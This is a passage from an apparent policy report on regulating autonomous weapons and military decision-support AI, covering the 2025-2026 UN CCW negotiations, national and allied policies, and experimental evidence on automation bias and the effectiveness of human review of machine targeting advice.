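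Later parts of the draft cover preparation and accountability. Before deployment, states should carry out legal reviews, review significant modifications and test the weapons in realistic simulations. They should also train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, provide understandable interfaces, and take steps against biased data and automation bias. The wording is firmer on incidents, where states "must" have effective ways to investigate possible violations.

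Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that the chair also moved the passage on human judgement and control from the section on existing legal duties to the one on duties specific to these weapons. This makes the passage harder to cite as a statement of current law.

### What the September 2026 report kept and lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ended early on Saturday. The final text is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, listed on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page for the meeting. Anyone quoting the report should use that document, because delegations were changing the wording until the last evening and earlier drafts are still in circulation.

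The most detailed press account of what survived is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Human Rights Watch listed the main losses. France named others a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
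| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Weapons that can identify, select and engage without an operator's intervention | Kept, but not where the people behind an attack choose the specific target and the time |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Command | Responsible chain of command, with regard for ethics | Command kept, ethics removed |
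| Limits on use | Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Scale, target types, duration and area kept |
| Mission parameters | No significant change without a human | Removed |
| Deactivation | Timely, or an automatic mechanism | Kept, as far as feasible |
| Modified weapons | Review of significant changes | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Removed |
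| Bias and automation bias | Measures against both | Kept |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people | Kept |

The Japanese account omits the number of engagements, although "scale" may cover it. The limit on changing mission parameters probably disappeared on the final evening, since Türkiye was still commenting on it that afternoon and France counted it among the missing elements the following week.

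Human Rights Watch also reported the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words was in the December draft; they entered the text in 2026. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still urging states to keep them, but they were gone four days later.

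Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. This is the most serious loss for someone drafting a framework, because testers would have used that guidance.

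The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" leaves "human" attached only to "judgment". Human Rights Watch had specifically asked states to attach it to both nouns. Greece also preferred the old wording. According to a United Nations transcript, it accepted the new one because the report makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The wording on legal reviews was at least one gain. It changed from "should" in December to "must" by the afternoon of 4 September, though Türkiye insisted that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations.

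The chair also clarified that whether the report covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If a commander gives a weapon a category of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack, the report covers it. If the commander picks out a particular formation, the report may not cover the weapon. The report clearly covers a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, but whether it covers one in manual mode is less certain. It would not cover a strike like the one on Minab, for which people had approved the target and set the time.

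### The November decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to decide the next step. The chair of one of its committees had proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiation a year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029.

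Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate was narrowed during the last night. By Friday afternoon delegates were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol", which then became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

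The expert group has until 2028 to develop by consensus an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. The group will also recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, so its legal force is undecided. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. The conference also endorsed the elements in the September report.

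This still goes further than the previous mandate, which only asked for elements. Switzerland, which presided, called it a significant step forward, according to the legal news service Jurist. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are accurate, but the consensus rule makes a binding protocol in 2028 unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

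Support for a treaty is much wider than the outcome suggests. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority. By November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed a non-binding call for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

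Until at least 2028, a framework should cite the September elements as agreed but non-binding text. Bans on autonomous weapons that target people remain contested proposals, no matter how many states favour them.

### Whether existing law is enough

Nobody in these talks disputes that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. Participants disagree about whether its general duties are enough and who should decide what those duties mean for a machine.

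Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. It also sees autonomous weapons as a way to reduce harm in war. Türkiye holds that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty, and that human control does not have to be constant and direct in every phase of use.

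The US legal argument is that nobody has shown a need for new limits, and that good use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. A US working paper of 4 November adds the practical argument that states can update a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States has also long objected to the vocabulary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued in 2025 that "human control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, and that states understood it differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing duties and specific measures instead. After the September report, it praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as critical advances, so it apparently objected to an open-ended standard more than to the idea of human control.

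Austria argues that without common rules, states will interpret the law in many different ways, which could undermine it. The ICRC makes a related criticism of the September report, that the group largely reaffirmed general principles because it could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It says the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support, but the report does not include it. Fortune (2026) reported that the joint appeal the ICRC and the UN renewed in August also called for less than a blanket ban.

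Human Rights Watch also raises concerns about accountability. Humanitarian law places duties on states and people, and In den Bosch told Reuters that some states see a possible accountability gap when a machine selects the target. The September report says that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but an investigator would still not know which person to hold responsible when a weapon attacks something nobody expected it to.

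Minab offers some support to each side. Another general rule would hardly have helped there, because the duty to verify was already binding. But that duty sets no limit on the age of an image, which is a reason to write detailed rules, though a ministry can do that without a treaty.

A treaty's main advantage over national rules is that a ministry cannot waive it when a war starts, but it binds only the states that join. A protocol without the United States, Russia or China would leave out many of the most advanced systems, which is one reason Japan and South Korea stress keeping the major powers in the talks. Supporters of a treaty can reply that these powers have had more than ten years of talks in which to join a common rule.

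Some of the disagreement is about facts. Whether autonomy reduces civilian harm depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the alternative, and trials can compare them. Tests can also show whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will attack. A drafter can ask for both results before a system enters service, even if the treaty question is unsettled.

### National and allied policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgement does not mean manual control. A person who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon can satisfy the directive without approving each shot.

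Other provisions are much easier to test:

- Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- They must complete engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily.
- If a system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, it must go through testing again.

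The last provision is close to material that was dropped from the UN report. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons. US forces already have a rule on retesting, which a drafter can borrow while noting that it is one country's policy.

Autonomous weapons that fall under the directive's special review need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Pentagon policy lets the deputy defence secretary waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. The law also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

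The June 2026 memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in September. Readers should check that the 2023 version is still in force before relying on the provisions above.

Australia takes a different approach, which it presented to the UN expert group in 2019 as its "system of control". It treats control as built up in layers over a weapon's life, including law and policy, design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement, targeting procedures and evaluation after use. This fits how armed forces work, since much of what a weapon will do is determined before an operator switches it on. It also gives auditors something to examine at each stage.

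A process with many layers of checks can look safer than it is. As the three reviewers in the previous section showed, checks add little if they all depend on the same information. An Australian legal review that relies entirely on the developer's test results cannot catch an error in those tests. A framework that uses this model should therefore state what evidence each layer relies on and have testers plant a fault early in the process to see which layer finds it. The layers also differ in status, because a treaty requires Australia to carry out the legal review, while Australia can change its training rules whenever it likes.

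Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Britain rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", and the policy does not specify how much involvement is enough. JSP 936, a 2024 defence ministry directive, turns the principles into procedures for AI projects across the armed forces.

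NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. These are political commitments, and each member applies them through its own procedures. NATO members, including the United States, have still endorsed explainability, traceability and reliability for military AI in general, although those words were cut from the UN report.

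A drafter can make a principle such as traceability concrete, for example by requiring every target recommendation to include the source and date of the data behind it. Auditors can then pick 50 past recommendations and try to reconstruct each one from the records. If they fail with ten, the system does not meet the principle in any useful sense.

### The gap around decision support

The NATO and British principles apply to all AI, including software that only advises, but most of the more detailed rules are narrower. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not apply to Maven. The UN report covers weapons, and excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the time. A decision-support system can influence thousands of these choices without being covered by either text.

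Governments have only recently begun to deal with military AI beyond autonomous weapons as a separate subject. SIPRI dates the growing attention to it to 2023. According to Klare (2026), the first UN meeting on the subject took place in June 2026 and covered AI for targeting and decision-making. It was an informal exchange of views, and the United States did not attend. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had voted against the resolution that set up the meeting, warning of a path towards global governance.

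A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has produced non-binding texts that also cover more than weapons. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 text. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed the next one, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. This drop in support makes the texts a weaker basis for a framework than their subject matter would suggest.

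The general law of armed conflict applies whether a target comes from an analyst or from software. But governments have worked out the details of testing, training, interfaces and automation bias only for weapons, not for decision-making technologies. The House bill on AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force would fill some of this gap in the United States if it became law.

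Drafters can fill more of the gap by borrowing from rules for weapons. The UN report's measures against automation bias make at least as much sense for an officer reading a ranked list as for one supervising a weapon. The US rule on retesting makes sense when a supplier updates the model that produces the ranking. Limits on area and duration transfer less well, because a recommendation has no range, but a commander can restrict a system to certain types of target or refuse to use it where the data is old.

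The framework should label such requirements as borrowed from rules for weapons. For example, the Pentagon requires retesting for weapons that change. Directive 3000.09 does not require a unit to retest Maven after an update, but the framework does, because a changed ranking can also put the wrong building on a target list.

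## Measuring how people decide with machine advice

The September 2026 UN report calls for measures against automation bias. Testing such a measure requires counting both how often people follow wrong advice from a machine and how often they reject correct advice, which is algorithm aversion. Both counts are needed because a warning that makes operators more suspicious can reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

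### Scoring a decision made with advice

In the usual experiment, a participant makes a decision alone, sees a piece of advice and then keeps or changes the answer. The experimenter knows the right answer and controls whether the advice is right, so every response fits into one of four boxes:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
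| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Counting how often people change their answers does not measure how well they use a machine's advice. Suppose a machine contradicts each of two officers 20 times and is right in ten of those cases. One officer switches only when the machine is right, and the other only when it is wrong. Both switch 50 percent of the time, but the first officer ends up with 20 correct answers and the second with none.

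The boxes are only useful when the advice contradicts the participant's first answer. If the participant already agrees with the machine, the experimenter can't learn anything about trust from seeing them keep their answer. Participants also need enough information to recognize when the advice is wrong. If a picture is too poor for anyone to identify the aircraft, it is sensible to follow well-tested software, even if it turns out to be wrong.

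This method measures errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission are very important in targeting. For example, an officer might let a strike go ahead because the software did not flag a school.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports this kind of experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

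The cadets, all from a compulsory course on international relations, took part in May 2025. The course director had emailed 529 cadets and offered a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the participants with 702 people from an earlier experiment with the public in nine countries, choosing those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In some of the harder rounds, one feature was invisible.

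After each first answer, a supposed team member made a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied three things about it:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether it was right

In the ninth condition, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to change their answer.

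| Measure | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Scored as algorithm aversion, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

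The estimates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public are the most useful because they exclude rounds without wrong advice. The statistical model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

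Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested as when it was still in testing, while the public sample barely distinguished between the two. Cadets were more positive than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to believe it is more accurate than people.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much weaker evidence. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 702 people would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. That is close to the reported 1,592, so the total apparently includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The advice was right in about half of these rounds, or roughly 800, and the researchers scored 718 of those as aversion. In many of the 718, the participant had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion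 was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias, but a framework should not rely on either conclusion until the rounds are recounted.

The same problem affects the figures for automation bias, but it probably makes the cadets look worse than they were. Participants could switch to the wrong answer only if their first answer was correct. Cadets did better in practice, so they probably had more correct first answers to switch from, and the real gap may be wider than the table shows.

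Kahn and colleagues lean towards West Point's training as the explanation for this gap but say they cannot prove it. Their own model gives that explanation little support, since knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also all at one US academy, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. They may also have tried harder at a task that resembled their future work. They were still students, and nobody has shown that serving officers would do as well.

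### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, reported the earlier experiment, which used the same aircraft task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each country, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more balanced.

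The results roughly followed this curve. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. People's confidence in their own ability also had an effect. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

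However, the main measure was how often people switched their answers, and it counted right and wrong advice together, so a fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. One additional analysis suggests better judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for those with the most background in AI rests on few people.

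If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the experiment included no training, so this is only a possibility to check when designing a course.

### Whether people and machines do better together

Requiring a human to approve each recommendation is often meant to make decisions more accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this idea in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

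People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an officer does when approving or rejecting a target.

Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81 percent and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

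Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

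The newer analysis also linked better results to dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

Designers of a framework should not conclude from the averages that reviewers are useless, because an average can count wrongly rejecting a strike on a tank and wrongly approving one on a school as one error each. A reviewer who rejects several good recommendations but stops one strike on a school would lower the average and still be worth having. The pooled figures do not show how often people catch rare and serious errors.

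### The Air Force's planning experiments

Military staff also have to write plans, known as courses of action. In 2025 the US Air Force compared staff and AI tools at this work in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The second and third sprints produced the most informative figures:

| | Second sprint, summer 2025 | Third sprint, September 2025 |
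| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choosing weapons and aircraft for given targets | Planning across several domains, including air, sea and the electromagnetic spectrum |
| Staff speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI speed | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Unusable staff plans | Not published | 52% |
| Unusable AI plans | 30% for one tool, no overall figure | 3% for the best tool, others not published |

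The published accounts of the second sprint differ in tone. A general involved in the programme said that some AI plans were not completely viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle. For example, the general told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that a plan might use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Henley's official Air Force account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true, since human staff also produce plans that don't work.

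Speed makes subtle errors harder to manage. Henley reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30 percent of 6,000 solutions were unusable, someone would have to find all 1,800 of them. The Air Force has not said whether the 30 percent figure describes either company's tool.

The third sprint's results, 97 percent for the best AI tool and 48 percent for staff, came from conditions that favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Participants had about 20 pages of background to absorb, and many forgot or misremembered parts of it. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. The company behind the best tool had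 reformatted the same material so that its software could use it.

Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The third sprint may therefore have been a weak test of the kind of error that had spoiled plans in the second.

There is no published figure from either sprint for how often staff caught a bad AI plan, which is the measurement a framework most needs. One participant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. More trust is welcome if people still find the missing 20 percent, but it is unclear from the accounts whether they did.

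In May 2026 the Air Force went further and linked three AI tools, one to identify objects, one to match them with weapons or other capabilities, and one to write plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports that an officer's team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. The article gives no error rates. Errors can accumulate across linked tools. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and never cancel out, the chain is right only about 91 percent of the time.

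### Time pressure, workload, training and explanations

**Time pressure.** In the nine-country experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with poorer visibility, so the figure does not isolate the effect of time. The Air Force's third sprint doesn't isolate it either, because participants faced stress, unfamiliar tasks and a deadline all at once. Haste very plausibly leads people to check less, but neither experiment shows how much more they check when given more time.

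**Workload.** The Air Force Research Laboratory collected workload data during the sprints, but the official accounts give no numbers. After a later sprint, a scientist from the laboratory said that well-designed teaming can free up an operator's cognitive resources (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*). Whether this helps with oversight depends on what the operator does with the spare capacity, and a commander who responds by assigning five times as many tasks uses it up.

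Training can reduce some effects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews older research in which the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The West Point results are compatible with this, since even the cadets followed some wrong advice.

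The evidence on explaining AI advice looks contradictory. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, but their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones. These findings would fit together if explanations make people accept more advice. When the AI is usually right, that improves the average result, but people also accept more of its errors. A trial of an explanation feature should therefore report results separately for right and wrong advice.

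Asking people to decide before they see the advice is more promising. Green cites two studies in which this helped. All participants in the aircraft experiments had to decide first, so their error rates may be lower than those of an officer who sees the machine's recommendation before deciding.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A fielded system should be right far more often, so its users may be less prepared for its errors.

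Aversion to machine advice can be just as dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Removing the system's advice would not have helped that crew.

### Calculating what a reviewer adds

Suppose that software checks a target list for protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, and misses 5 percent of them. A reviewer working independently would miss 10 percent. If both check every target, a protected site stays on the list only if both miss it:

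0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

Now suppose that the reviewer accepts the software's verdict without checking 80 percent of the time. The joint miss rate becomes:

0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.041, or 4.1 percent

Out of 1,000 protected sites, the software misses 50. The reviewer passes 40 of these without checking, then checks the other ten and misses one, which leaves 41 on the list. The reviewer has caught nine of the software's errors, and would have caught 45 by checking all 50 with the same accuracy.

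All these numbers are invented, and the calculation makes four assumptions:

- The reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. If both rely on the same outdated record, as apparently happened at Minab, the reviewer might miss 60 percent of the sites that the software missed. The joint rate would then be 4.6 percent, and even checking everything would leave 3 percent.
- The reviewer is equally likely to skip any site. Someone who checks the targets that look odd could do better, provided that the software's errors look odd.
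- The reviewer never removes a correct warning. If they wrongly cleared 2 percent of the 950 sites that the software had flagged, another 19 would stay on the list. The total would be 60, which is worse than the software alone.
- Anything that the reviewer catches comes off the list.

With the original error rates, a reviewer could skip at most about 11 percent of checks and keep the joint rate at or below 1 percent. Improving the software helps less if people respond by checking less. Halving its misses to 2.5 percent would lower the joint rate to about 2.1 percent if the reviewer still skipped 80 percent of checks, but only to about 2.4 percent if the reviewer began skipping 95 percent.

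None of the experiments above measured the share of targets that real reviewers accept unchecked. A unit could estimate it from logs of whether a reviewer opened the imagery or another source before approving a target. The estimate would probably be too low, because a reviewer can open a file without examining it.

### From vignettes to combat

The aircraft experiments use vignettes, which are short imagined situations. Horowitz and Kahn give reasons to think that the results apply to real military decisions. They note that relatively junior personnel do use decision aids to identify aircraft, and they see no reason why the public would approach the task differently. They also cite research in which experts and the public made decisions of similar quality. Their later work weakens this argument, since West Point cadets made less than half as many automation-bias errors as a comparable public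 sample.

In *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021) reviewed models of decision-making for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory and found that the need for realistic conditions is emphasized in all of them. In one of their examples, a helicopter commander was flying soldiers to capture someone at a house. Three minutes away, the commander saw a wall around the house that had not appeared in the preflight imagery. The soldiers had no ladders, and landing outside the wall would have given the target time to react.

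This commander first had to notice the wall and work out what it meant for the mission. A vignette that supplies two options and a recommendation skips that part of the decision, although a machine can influence it too, for instance by drawing attention to one part of a screen and away from another.

The other differences make it hard to say whether error rates in combat would be higher or lower overall. Participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and the advice was often wrong, which probably made them more careful than users of a fielded system would be. But no lives were at risk and they did not have to justify their answers to a superior, which probably made them less careful. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure how people decide in the tenth hour of a shift.

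Field studies of civilian professionals offer some help because they cover real decisions. They show over-reliance, harmful overrides and successful oversight. Green cites research on London police, who judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Child welfare staff in Pennsylvania did better and overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

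A drafter can reasonably use the vignette studies to decide which errors to look for and how to score them, but should not put the studies' error rates into a safety case. To get rates for a safety case, a force has to run the same kind of scoring in a realistic exercise, with the people and equipment it intends to use.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They cover civilian uses such as courts, policing and welfare, but much of their language resembles that of the military rules. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

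Green argues that these policies rely on abilities that people mostly lack. Under the policies that call for meaningful input, overseers are supposed to override the algorithm when necessary, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. But people often override good advice and accept bad advice, explanations do not reliably help them, and automation bias persists after training. The basic arrangement is also a problem, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

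Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The operators had made mistakes, but other people had chosen the system. The companies behind it and the police chief blamed the investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

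Green would keep humans involved in decisions but require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Secrecy would make public review of targeting software difficult, but a ministry could still require the evidence and give it to a legislative committee with security clearance.

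Several replies accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes research on oversight as mixed and tries to identify when oversight is effective. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* still considers oversight a necessary safeguard, but warns that it may give only an illusion of control unless policies specify the conditions it needs. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* points out that overseers may have harmful incentives as well as too little competence. For example, even a well-trained officer has a reason not to look closely if superiors reward quick approvals.

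Green's argument is most convincing when a person looks at the same information as a more accurate machine and tries to guess when it is wrong, as with the hotel reviews. It is less convincing when the person has information that the machine lacks. For example, a reviewer with a recent photograph of a building does not need to be better than the software at analysing old records. The argument also does not release commanders from a legal duty to judge an attack, even if the evidence shows that they do it badly.

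The EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, shows how hard such a requirement is to write. The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers sufficiently understand a system's limits. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law wrongly assumes AI systems allow effective oversight by design. For targeting software, a trial with planted errors could measure effectiveness, but a ministry would still have to decide how many missed errors, such as a school marked as a target, it would accept.

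## Specifying what the human must be able to do

Green's critique applies to rules that put a person into a process without regard to what the person can do there. A framework avoids this mistake by describing the person's role in enough detail to test it, including what they must know, how long they have and what happens if they refuse. Existing accounts of the role by campaigners, governments and philosophers are a good place to start.

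### Four accounts of the human role

**Meaningful human control.** The campaign organisation Article 36, which takes its name from the treaty provision on legal reviews, first proposed this standard. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a promise by the British government that weapons would always be under human control. British military doctrine had meanwhile described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and potentially a legal one. Article 36 replied that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It proposed three requirements for each individual attack:

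- Information: the operator and planners know about the target area, the reason for suggesting this target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- Action: a human takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

This standard is demanding because it applies to each "individual attack". One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 holds that control is no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely assessment. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. The proposal does not specify how much information or time is enough, or where one attack ends and the next begins. A person must start the attack, but the proposal does not require that anyone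 be able to stop it.

**Tracking and tracing.** In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give meaningful human control a theoretical basis. They adapted a philosophical account in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing.

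The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is how the system would behave if the facts were different. It would have to register any children at the target and change its behaviour, without reporting children who were not there. Good past results are not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The chain at Minab failed the condition because the target record stayed the same after part of a base became a school.

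The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but think commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody meets the condition. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The reported confusion over whether Maven checked for outdated records looks similar.

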